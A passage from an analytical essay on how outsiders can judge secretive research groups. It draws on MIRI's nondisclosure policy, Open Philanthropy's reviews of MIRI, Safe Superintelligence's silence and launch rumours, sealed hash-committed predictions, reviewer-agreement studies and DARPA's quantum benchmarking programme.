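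Successful replication by other researchers is better evidence of credibility than another paper. In 2012 Glenn Begley, a former head of cancer research at the drug company Amgen, and Lee Ellis reported that Amgen's scientists had tried to confirm 53 landmark studies before building on them, and had succeeded with only six. Many of the others had inspired hundreds of further papers, so the attention a study receives from other researchers does not show that its findings can be repeated.

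Papers that cite a study after it has failed to replicate often don't mention the failure. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021), Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared papers in psychology, economics and general science that had passed or failed large replication projects, and found that only 12% of later citations to a failed study acknowledged the failure. A funder should therefore look for replications rather than rely on citations. In AI, whether outsiders can replicate a result often depends on whether the laboratory has released the model or shown that its method works on one they can obtain.

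Adoption by a competitor is also good evidence, because the competitor wastes its own time and money if the method is useless. In October 2023 Anthropic published research on sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into many components that people can often interpret. A separate group published similar work at about the same time. In 2024 OpenAI applied the technique to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released hundreds of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models. Neither company had any reason to flatter Anthropic, so their investment was better evidence that the original work was competent than Anthropic's own follow-up papers were.

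Competitors who agree can still all be wrong. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A much simpler method did better, especially on requests unlike those in the training data. The team said it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

This report of failure was unusually informative because the team was criticising an approach it had invested heavily in. The team named the task and the simpler method that performed better, so other researchers could check the comparison or argue that the task was the wrong one. If funders began to reward negative results, a group could fill its record with trivial ones, but it would be much harder to fake the decision to abandon a major project.

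How a group corrects its mistakes is mainly evidence of its honesty. In January 2020, just over a year after winning a Nobel Prize, the chemist Frances Arnold retracted a recent paper because her laboratory could not reproduce the results, and she apologised publicly for not checking it carefully enough. That is stronger evidence of honesty than giving up a claim only after outsiders have obtained the data. A record with no corrections is harder to interpret, because the group may be exceptionally careful or may never have rechecked its work. One way to find out is to choose a few of its older papers and ask the group which of their conclusions it still believes.

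## What can be inferred when an organisation publishes nothing?

Some organisations publish no papers for outsiders to check. Whether this is evidence of anything depends on how often a group that is making progress towards its goal would also publish nothing.

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched American and British journals for new work on nuclear fission and found almost none. The leading physicists in the field had stopped publishing on it. He wrote to Stalin, correctly, that the research must have become secret and that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. He could infer this because he knew how often these physicists normally published, and because few things other than a weapons programme would have made them all stop at once.

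A new laboratory has no publication record, so its silence is harder to interpret than that of a laboratory that used to publish. If it would publish whenever it had something important to report, each year of silence makes it slightly less credible. For example, if 30% of groups that are on track and 20% of the rest would publish something important in any given year, a year of silence has a likelihood ratio of 70/80, or about 0.88. Five such years have a combined ratio of about 0.51, which would lower an estimated 10% chance that the laboratory is on track to about 5%.

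Once a group has announced that it won't publish, its silence is very weak evidence of whether it is on track, because it would be silent either way. But the decision to adopt the policy may be evidence. If 5% of on-track groups choose secrecy and 15% of the rest do, the choice has a likelihood ratio of one third, and the estimated probability that the group is on track should fall from 10% to about 4% when the policy is announced. Nobody knows the real percentages, so outsiders have to examine the group's reasons and ask whether a group with nothing to show would find them just as convenient.

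### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

After years of publishing its research, MIRI announced in November 2018 that most of its new results would stay internal unless it explicitly decided to release them (MIRI, 2018). The policy applied to a programme it had begun in 2017 to find a different foundation for AI, one that would be easier to understand and align from the start. Nearly all modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which means making many small adjustments that reduce the system's errors, and the resulting systems are very hard to understand.

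MIRI gave five reasons for the policy. It was in a hurry, because it thought AI might cause a catastrophe and didn't know how long it had. It doubted that its half-formed ideas would be much use to other people. Explaining them took time, and researchers felt pressure to justify their intuitions to a wide audience. Some of the ideas might help others build more capable AI. Finally, researchers thought more freely when they could share an idea with colleagues first and decide later whether it was safe to publish.

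A group that was making no progress could say it was too rushed to write, so this reason does little to distinguish good groups from bad ones.

MIRI used the example of Michael Faraday to explain why publishing half-formed ideas could wait. Faraday discovered a great deal about electricity and magnetism but could describe it only in hundreds of pages of notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. MIRI argued that most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. But Maxwell got to the equations by reading Faraday, so the example also supports showing early ideas to a few capable outsiders.

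MIRI's fear that publishing would advance AI capabilities is harder to dismiss. It compared two kinds of mathematical advance. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which shows how large the error could be but doesn't make computers faster. Probability theory was central to the development of machine learning. MIRI couldn't predict which kind of advance its work would resemble, so it preferred to wait before publishing. This was a reasonable precaution, but outsiders couldn't assess it without seeing the research. The same reasoning could also justify secrecy almost indefinitely, since nearly any idea about intelligence might turn out to matter in ten years.

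MIRI had some evidence that secrecy helped people think. It had held retreats where everyone agreed not to share ideas outside the group, and researchers reported that their brainstorming went further. However, these were the impressions of its own staff, and MIRI reported no comparison with ordinary meetings.

MIRI said it expected its nondisclosure policy to make recruitment harder, reduce the useful criticism it received, and leave donors unsure whether its work deserved support. It still expected the policy to speed up its research significantly overall.

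Donors found MIRI harder to judge under its nondisclosure policy. The pseudonymous analyst Larks, who compared AI safety charities every year, wrote in 2019 that there were strong arguments for the policy but that it made MIRI very difficult to evaluate. Even some insiders may have been unable to vouch for the research. Jessica Taylor, who left MIRI's research staff in 2017, wrote in 2021 that she had learned almost nothing about her colleagues' secret projects, and that researchers had been told not to ask one another about them.

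Even so, donors kept funding MIRI, which reported about $6.4 million in support for that year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy (MIRI, 2020). Smaller donors couldn't tell from these figures whether Open Philanthropy had seen promising private results or was relying on MIRI's earlier work.

In December 2020 Soares announced that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Some staff left. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter, partly because it wanted firmer plans to show donors first.

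MIRI deserves credit for disclosing the failure, because outsiders had no way to discover it and MIRI could probably have gone on reporting steady progress for several more years. An organisation that volunteers such bad news is probably honest about other things too.

Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Poor execution would count against MIRI's competence and a flawed theory against its direction, but outsiders couldn't tell which it was either, because they had no research to examine. More outside criticism might have helped MIRI find the problem or stop sooner. Soares also said the work had gone too slowly, which is disappointing for a policy meant to speed it up, although it might have gone even more slowly in public.

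An outsider in 2019 could not have known that MIRI would give up on the project within about a year, but there were grounds for doubt. MIRI had said in 2018 that people would have to judge its progress mostly from abstract arguments, with little support from working demonstrations. In December 2019 it told donors that it was making "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results. The claim of "steady progress" was almost no evidence of success, because nearly any organisation would say the same of a programme it was still running. The admission of disappointment was more informative. If failing programmes are twice as likely as successful ones to lead to such an admission, an outsider who had given the project a 10% chance of success should have lowered that to about 5%.

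MIRI's later work is much easier to examine. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and communication ahead of alignment research, which its leaders thought very unlikely to succeed in time. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a halt to advanced AI development in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Readers can assess the book's arguments, but not the private research of 2017 to 2020, which presumably contributed to the authors' pessimism.

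### Safe Superintelligence's record

SSI has been secretive from the beginning. When Sutskever, Levy and Gross launched it in June 2024, they described safe superintelligence as "our mission, our name" and their entire product roadmap (Hetzner, 2024). They also promised no interim releases, according to *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model* (2026), an analysis by the forecasting company FutureSearch. The silence therefore can't have begun as a way to hide a failure, and the lack of a product is not a missed target.

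It has raised money in three known rounds.

| Date | Amount | Reported valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| July 2026 | $5 billion, from Nvidia | Not disclosed |

The $32 billion valuation comes from unnamed sources in Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. The same article reports an investment by Nvidia, so Nvidia was already a shareholder before its larger investment. The companies did not disclose the size of that larger investment, and the $5 billion figure comes from a person briefed on the deal, who spoke to Seetharaman of Reuters.

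The three rounds add up to $8 billion, which is also The Economist's total. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives $7 billion, and SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gives more than $7 billion, possibly because they left out the first round. The $2 billion in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* matches the 2025 round alone. Sutskever said in late 2025 that SSI had raised $3 billion, so the total is probably $8 billion if the report about Nvidia is correct.

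In mid-2025 Gross, one of SSI's three founders and its chief executive, left to join Meta's new superintelligence laboratory after Meta reportedly tried and failed to buy the company. Sutskever took over as chief executive and Levy became president.

Gross presumably knew far more about SSI's research than any journalist, and people don't often leave a company they expect to build superintelligence soon. But he may have left for money, for different work or because of a disagreement, and SSI's refusal to sell suggests that Sutskever, who knew at least as much, still believed in the research.

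Most of what the public knows about SSI's plans comes from Sutskever's interviews. The most detailed was with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. FutureSearch dates that interview to July 2026, but *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a forum post written on the day the interview came out, dates it to 25 November 2025.

In the interview, Patel asked whether SSI still planned a "straight shot", meaning it would go directly to superintelligence without selling anything on the way. Sutskever answered "Maybe". He liked being insulated from competition, but gave two reasons the plan might change. Superintelligence might take a long time to build, and people would understand powerful AI much better if they could see it working. He added that even a straight shot would involve gradual release, and that he now considered it more important to deploy AI incrementally and in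 advance.

FutureSearch treats these remarks as one reason SSI might release something soon. But Sutskever made them eight months before Nvidia's investment in July 2026, and no release followed, so they are a weaker reason than if he had made them in the month of the investment.

When Patel asked why people can learn a skill from far fewer examples than AI systems need, Sutskever said he had opinions about the principle involved, but that circumstances made it hard to discuss in detail. According to The Decoder, he has since said only that SSI is studying "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions".

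SSI's wish to avoid commercial pressure explains why it has no product, but not why it has published no papers. DeepMind published research for years before it had a major product. A better explanation is that SSI fears competitors would copy its ideas, as a successful laboratory might. The forum post argues, however, that researchers can discuss ideas in general terms without making them easy to copy, and suggests that SSI doesn't yet have any great ideas its rivals lack. This is only a guess, but secrecy would hide a lack of ideas as well as it would protect good ones.

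The risk of being copied is a much weaker excuse for silence about safety. SSI says that its safety work will stay ahead of its capabilities. It could explain how it measures this, what result would make it stop, and who would decide whether to release a system, all without describing an algorithm. Its competitors would gain little, and the public could compare its conduct with its commitments. A company in fierce competition can publish some evidence of its progress. OpenAI published its models' perplexity over time, partly to win support for a shared measure, even though it considered the figures commercially sensitive.

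Sutskever also told Patel that SSI had enough computing power "to convince ourselves and anyone else" that its approach was correct. This is the closest he came to naming a milestone, but he gave no date or test. The clearest sign since then that SSI has convinced an outsider is Nvidia's investment, which followed what NVIDIA (2026) called "rare access" to the research.

### The launch that did not happen

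When an organisation reveals little, other people's claims about it attract more attention than they deserve. SiliconANGLE reported that Nvidia had credited SSI with several significant research milestones. But the companies mentioned no milestones in their joint statement. They said that SSI had been pursuing a new research direction, and Sutskever said that the research was "worthy of scaling up".

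A few days later, in early August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted that he had just gained access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. He did not say whose model it was, but his firm had invested in SSI, so people inferred that it was SSI's. Andrew Curran, who writes about AI, then passed on an unverified rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability to learn new things after the main training is over. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 put these clues together in *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) and concluded that Sutskever's model might be coming.

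August ended without a launch. By early December 2026 SSI still does not appear to have released a model, a product or a paper.

The three clues looked stronger together than they were. Only Baker had named SSI, and the others may have been talking about a different company or repeating the same gossip. SSI had not promised anything, so it didn't miss a target. The episode is mainly evidence about how reliable such rumours are. It gave outsiders no reason to lower their estimate of SSI in September unless they had raised it in August.

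FutureSearch did raise its forecast. In August it gave SSI a 38% chance of publicly releasing or announcing anything in 2026, and after the rumour came to nothing it cut this to 8%. It also forecast what SSI's first public release would be by the end of 2028:

| First public release | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing by the end of 2028 | 42% |
| Research publication or demonstration | 30% |
| Model that customers can use online, or a service for developers | 21% |
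| Product for businesses | 4% |
| Product for consumers | 3% |

Together, the forecasts imply that if SSI has released nothing by the end of 2026, it has a 54% chance of releasing something in the following two years.

FutureSearch considers SSI the neolab that most credibly challenges the leading laboratories. Neolabs are heavily funded research companies that well-known AI researchers have recently founded. FutureSearch expects SSI to match the leaders' best models in about April 2031, possibly without having shown the public anything. If a forecaster this hopeful expects a long silence, the silence can't be strong evidence that SSI is failing.

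SSI is still unusual. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 neolabs founded over two years, slightly more than half of which had published code. Many laboratories with similar worries about competitors have therefore found something they could publish.

An outsider should probably lower their estimate that SSI is on track only a little. If 80% of on-track laboratories with SSI's policy would have released nothing by now, and 90% of those not on track, the likelihood ratio is 0.89, and an estimate of 10% falls to 9%. However, SSI has given the public almost no reason to raise the estimate. The silence would become more worrying if other laboratories published ideas like SSI's and SSI still released nothing, because it would no longer have a secret to protect.

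### Review in confidence and delayed release

An organisation with good reasons for secrecy can still give outsiders evidence, most simply by letting a few independent experts read the research under a confidentiality agreement and publish their verdict. The organisation should promise beforehand that the verdict will appear whatever it is, because otherwise it could ask several experts and let only the satisfied ones speak. Reviewers of MIRI's private programme could have told donors in 2019 how disappointing the results were without describing any of them.

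An organisation can also withhold a result and publish it later. In January 1941 Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues sent the journal *Physical Review* a report of their discovery of plutonium. Physicists had agreed to hold back work that might help Germany build a bomb, which was part of the silence that Flyorov noticed. The journal printed the report in 1946 with the date it had arrived, so readers could see what the group had known and when.

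An AI laboratory that keeps its results secret could promise to publish them after three years, unless an outside panel agreed that they were still dangerous. A laboratory with good results would usually lose little by this, because competitors tend to catch up within that time. A laboratory without results would be much less likely to make the promise, because it would have nothing to show when the time came. The promise would therefore be some evidence of progress even before the three years were over.

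### Sealed predictions

Scientists have long wanted to prove that they knew something without revealing what it was. In 1610 Galileo thought he had seen two companions on either side of Saturn. He sent Johannes Kepler and others a jumble of 37 letters that, in the right order, announced the discovery in Latin. Kepler rearranged them into a sentence about two moons of Mars. Since the same letters could spell more than one message, a dishonest astronomer could have waited to learn which one was true and then claimed to have meant it all along.

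Cryptographic hash functions solve this problem. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short code. A common one, SHA-256, always produces a 64-character code. Changing a single comma in the text produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

A laboratory could seal a prediction as follows:

1. It writes down exactly what it expects to achieve, including the test, the pass mark and the date. For example, it might predict that by the end of 2027 its system will play ten unfamiliar video games as well as a skilled person after two hours' practice at each.
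2. It adds a long string of random characters. Without them, a competitor could write out likely predictions, compute the code for each and see which one matched.
3. It runs the whole text through the hash function and publishes the code somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
4. When the date arrives, it publishes the text and the random characters. Anyone can then compute the code and check that it matches.

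A match proves that the laboratory had written the prediction by the time it published the code, but somebody still has to check whether the prediction came true.

The laboratory could change its prediction afterwards only if it had prepared two texts with the same code. Finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts with SHA-256. A computer making a billion billion attempts a second would need roughly ten trillion years.

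Researchers may find faster methods, as they did for an older function, SHA-1. In 2017 a team produced two different files with the same SHA-1 code. Thezvi's *AI #197* reports that in early December 2026, US agencies and large technology companies urged a rapid move to new kinds of cryptography after recent advances. Hash functions do a different job from encryption, but the code for a prediction sealed for ten years has to stay secure through ten years of such advances. The laboratory can protect the prediction by publishing codes from two unrelated hash functions and leaving a copy of the text with a notary.

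Sealing many predictions and opening only the successful ones is a far easier way to cheat. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. A laboratory could seal every set in an afternoon, wait for the results, and open only the correct one. It would look remarkably well informed, because a random guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but it was certain to succeed. Checking the code would not expose the trick, because the laboratory did write that text in advance.

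Outsiders can prevent this by insisting that the laboratory name one place where it will post its codes, number them, and promise to open every one by a fixed date. Outsiders then ignore codes posted anywhere else and count any that stay sealed as failures. The laboratory that sealed 1,024 sets of answers would have one success and 1,023 failures. The predictions still have to meet the usual conditions for a useful milestone.

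A laboratory can also use sealing to prove that it had an idea before anyone else published it. In November 2025 Sutskever could have sealed a page describing the learning principle that he would not discuss with Patel. If another laboratory published the same idea in 2028 and it worked, he could open the page and prove that SSI had thought of it years earlier. This would be good evidence of SSI's competence, unless SSI had also sealed dozens of other ideas.

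### Supervised tests

In 1535 the Italian mathematicians Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior each challenged the other to solve 30 problems. Tartaglia had found a way to solve certain cubic equations but kept it secret. He solved all of Fior's problems, while Fior solved hardly any of his. People could tell from this result that Tartaglia had a method, even without seeing it.

An AI laboratory could invite a similar challenge. Independent testers would bring new tasks to a secure room, give them to the system and publish the scores, while the laboratory kept its model and methods secret. The tasks need to be new because the laboratory could train the system on any it already knew. The testers also have to make sure that nobody is secretly helping the system. The Turk, a chess-playing machine shown across Europe in the 18th century, had a human player hidden inside. The laboratory can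 publish a hash of the model file before the test, so that later testers can confirm they have the same model.

Sutskever's remarks suggest a test for SSI. If it has found a better way for machines to learn, its system should pick up an unfamiliar skill from far fewer examples than a competitor's model needs. SSI could let testers compare the two, using similar amounts of computing power, without explaining how its system works. A clear win would be strong evidence of competence but much weaker evidence that the system was safe.

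The test would put SSI at a disadvantage, because competitors can benefit just from learning that something is possible. After August 1945, every government knew that an atomic bomb would work and could spend money on one with more confidence. If SSI feared this, the testers could publish a hash of the scores immediately and hold back the scores themselves for a year, so that nobody could alter them without being detected.

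## How much can outside reviewers tell?

Independent experts who review an organisation's research may lack the time, access or background to judge it well. Open Philanthropy ran into all three problems when it tried to assess MIRI, and published an unusually frank account of the attempt.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016, while deciding how much money to give MIRI, Open Philanthropy asked for the work MIRI considered its most noteworthy from the previous 18 months. MIRI sent four papers and an unpublished result, logical induction. All five were part of agent foundations, MIRI's mathematical research on how an ideal reasoning agent would work.

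Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano, one of its own advisers, might have helped to write. These precautions were sensible, but they mean the five pieces were not necessarily MIRI's best.

Christiano took part along with three other technical advisers, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Each paper had two reviewers from this group. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student, so each paper had one or two outside reviewers. None of these eight assessed logical induction, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. MIRI instead presented it to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy.

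Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and talked to its staff many times. Once all the reviews were in, the advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff met for a day to discuss how good the research was and whether it mattered.

They found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". They compared the five pieces to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and thought a student with a supervisor would have done substantially more. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, though these pieces were only part of its work.

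The advisers generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI worked on would be crucial to making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its view of the work's relevance particularly tentative, but ten years later that view seems right. All the leading AI systems use deep learning, and MIRI now prioritises policy and communication.

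The reviewers admired one paper, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. It deals with a program that replaces itself with a new version only after proving that the new version is safe. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent logical system powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The program therefore can't simply assume that everything its successor might prove from the same axioms is true. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that lets a logical system reason about slightly weaker versions of itself, in a tower whose height depends on the strength of its initial assumptions.

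In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that the authors had not yet tried their method on a program that updates itself.

Two of Open Philanthropy's advisers reviewed the same paper for its value to AI safety. One thought it about as promising as other proposals in the field, while the other thought it less promising because real AI systems would probably rely on rules of thumb rather than proofs. The paper was good evidence of MIRI's competence, but even reviewers who admired it could disagree about its direction.

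### What MIRI predicted

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked Soares to forecast them. He published his forecasts in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016). Those for the outside reviewers follow.

| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Not an important result |
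| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Not an important result |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |

Soares was right that the reviewers would mostly be unimpressed, but he gave the paper they liked most only a 10% chance of a good review. He wasn't badly wrong overall, because his four forecasts, if independent, implied about a 50% chance that at least one paper would get a good review.

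MIRI also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they didn't have time for enough discussion with its researchers. If so, the poor reviews had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly have changed anyone's mind. But a group making no progress would have every reason to predict the same thing. MIRI deserves some credit for writing this down beforehand, since it can't have invented the excuse after seeing the reviews. However, Dewey had far more discussion than the outside reviewers and was still unconvinced, which counts against the excuse.

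Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a different reason to expect poor reviews. He thought a technique people could use in a safe AI would have a simple core, and most reviewers would think they could have come up with it themselves. In his view, MIRI's proofs looked difficult in places because MIRI was still confused. Reviewers who judged results by how hard they were to obtain would therefore tend to admire the wrong work.

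A deep idea can be easy to explain. The central idea of public-key encryption takes only a page, but cryptographers recognised its importance almost at once. If neither difficulty nor expert opinion counts as evidence of depth, an outsider can't tell whether a simple idea is deep.

Soares objected more specifically to how Open Philanthropy divided up the work. *Inductive Coherence* describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that respects the logical relations between them. For example, the probabilities of two claims that contradict each other can't add up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence* describes a way to learn from patterns, such as the apparent randomness of the digits of pi. Soares agreed that neither paper was particularly compelling alone. Surprisingly, the simplest methods for the two tasks didn't work together, and MIRI's attempts to combine them led to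 logical induction. In its public response, MIRI (2016) said this made it more confident than the reviewers that the earlier papers were steps in the right direction.

Soares and the advisers disagreed about the work's relevance mostly for reasons outside the mathematics. Soares agreed that people would probably build the first very advanced AI systems without a principled understanding of how they reasoned. But he thought such systems would be harder to align than the advisers expected, and that basic research could more easily change which kind of AI came first. So far it hasn't. Nobody yet knows how hard it will be to align the systems people did build, so even if the advisers were right that MIRI's work wouldn't help, they may have underestimated how badly the world needed something like it.

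A donor who gave to MIRI that winter published a dissent from the review, calling the comparison to a graduate student unfair. Much of the work in a new field is turning vague worries into precise problems, whereas a student in an established field usually starts with a precise problem. The donor knew Oxford's doctoral students in mathematics and thought it plausible that MIRI's output matched that of some of the most talented students there.

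But the donor didn't fully endorse MIRI's approach either, and found some of its writing unclear. MIRI's staff had repeatedly failed to explain why decision theory mattered for AI safety, then succeeded more than a year later. A reviewer reading an unclear argument can't tell at the time whether it will later be explained well or has no substance.

### From $500,000 to $3.75 million

Open Philanthropy thought it could make a case for giving MIRI any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The highest figure would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy settled on $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget.

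Open Philanthropy made the grant mostly for reasons other than the quality of MIRI's papers. Few people were clearly qualified to judge MIRI's work, so the review might be wrong. MIRI had written in depth about the alignment problem as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did, and it drew new researchers into the field. Open Philanthropy also wanted to compensate MIRI for the staff time it had spent on the review. In making the grant, Open Philanthropy judged that MIRI's work was worth pursuing, in Larry Laudan's sense. Anyone who took the grant as an endorsement of the research would have been badly misled, but Open Philanthropy reduced that risk by explaining its reasons at length.

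In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It attributed the increase largely to one very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety, whom others in the field generally regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

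Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical on balance. Open Philanthropy had become more confident only that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. That year Dewey put the chance that the research would be very helpful at around 10%. But the new grant surprised at least one critic, who lost a $1,000 bet, made at even odds, that Open Philanthropy's next assessment of MIRI's research would be no more favourable.

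An enthusiastic review should count for less the more people the funder asked. Suppose an outstanding researcher has a 40% chance of being excited by valuable work and a 10% chance of being excited by work that won't matter. If the funder asks one researcher, an enthusiastic answer is four times as likely when the work is valuable. If it asks 12, it is almost certain to find at least one enthusiast for valuable work, but it also has a 72% chance of finding one for work that won't matter. Finding an enthusiast is then only about 1.4 times as likely when the work is valuable.

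Open Philanthropy did not publish how many people it had approached about logical induction. Most of the 2016 reviewers had judged other papers, so that number shouldn't include all of them.

Later grants were larger still. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) describes a grant of about $2.65 million over two years, an amount a committee set by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy awarded a further $7.7 million in 2020, the year MIRI gave up on its main private project. The smallest of the four grants had the most detailed public assessment.

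### How often reviewers agree

With so few reviewers per paper, Open Philanthropy might have reached a different verdict if it had asked other people. The NeurIPS conference organisers have twice measured how much the choice of reviewers matters.

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence gave 166 of the submitted papers to two committees, which decided on them independently.

| | Committee B accepted | Committee B rejected |
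|---|---|---|
| Committee A accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee A rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed about 43 papers, or 26%, and most of their agreement was about which papers to reject. Committee B rejected half of the papers that committee A accepted. If committee B had picked the same number of papers at random, it would have rejected about three-quarters of them, so the reviewers did better than chance but far from perfectly.

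In 2021, Cortes and Lawrence checked how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers. Higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, but not among papers the conference had accepted. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying excellent ones.

Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment at NeurIPS in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed about 23% of them, and the organisers estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if they ran the process again. They also calculated that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary choices. This is a problem for a funder who wants to find the one excellent alignment group among many respectable ones.

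Reviewers of grant applications may agree even less. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, asked 43 experienced scientists to rate 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two ratings of the same application were on average no closer than two ratings of different applications. However, all 25 were good enough that the NIH eventually funded them, and the scientists would presumably have agreed more if some had been terrible.

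In an earlier study, Pier's team found that discussion brought the members of each panel closer to agreement but moved different panels further apart. A consensus formed in a meeting is therefore weaker evidence than the same opinion reached separately. Open Philanthropy's advisers wrote their reviews before the day-long meeting, which makes their agreement stronger evidence.

Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, found evidence that reviewers have some ability to predict how productive research will be. They examined more than 130,000 NIH research grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. When a grant's score was worse by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread), the research led to 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. This held after they allowed for the scientist's previous record, institution and career stage, so the reviewers were not just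 rewarding famous applicants.

In 2016, Ferric Fang and colleagues reanalysed the best-scoring of these grants and found that scores within this group hardly predicted which grants would be productive. The studies are compatible, because reviewers can tell strong work from weak but have trouble ranking the strong. A slight tendency to be right also shows up clearly across 130,000 grants but is little help in judging any one of them.

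More reviewers can make a verdict more reliable. Suppose r is the share of the variation in individual reviewers' scores that reflects real differences in the work, with the rest due to taste and chance. The share for the average score of k reviewers is:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r, the share of variation in one reviewer's scores that comes from differences between papers, is 20%, the share rises to 33% for the average of two reviewers and 67% for the average of eight. Having eight people read one paper is therefore much more informative than splitting them into pairs to read four papers.

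The formula assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes, and in a small field they often don't. All four of Open Philanthropy's advisers had co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose approach, unlike MIRI's, was based on machine learning. They may have been right to prefer that approach, but ten more reviewers with the same preference would have added little. Open Philanthropy noticed that Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. This may be because he understood the work better, or because the people who spend years on such problems are those who find them interesting.

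### The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

Quantum computing also has too few judges who are both qualified and disinterested. Companies promise machines that could outperform ordinary computers on some problems, but the components make frequent errors, and nobody has yet built a large machine that corrects them well enough to be widely useful. In 2024 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative to find out whether anyone can build a useful one by 2033, meaning one whose computations are worth more than the machine costs.

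IBM (2026) describes a three-stage review in its October announcement. In Stage A, a company presents a concept for the machine and a plausible way to reach it. In Stage B, it submits a complete research plan, along with the risks and how it would reduce them, and DARPA's experts spend a year examining this material. In Stage C, an independent team tests the company's hardware.

By October 2026 DARPA had evaluated more than 20 companies. The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking* lists six in Stage C. Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ had just entered it, while Microsoft and PsiQuantum had reached it through an earlier pilot programme. DARPA expects more companies to follow, so one that isn't yet in Stage C has not necessarily failed.

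DARPA's review is better than an ordinary panel in several ways. The final test has a definition and a date, and companies have to explain their whole route to it rather than send in their best papers. The reviewers can see confidential work. DARPA pays the companies rather than being paid by them, and it wants an accurate answer because the US government has to prepare for machines that could break its encryption. DARPA also says it isn't running a competition, so its reviewers can pass every company or none.

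The companies describe their selection in stronger terms. IBM's research director said it "validates the strength" of the company's path. IonQ called it a significant vote of confidence and announced an agreement worth up to $300 million through 2029. But funding beyond an initial amount depends on future budgets and DARPA's decisions, and the serious testing of hardware begins in Stage C. Reaching Stage C suggests that experts looked hard for a fatal flaw in the plan and didn't find one.

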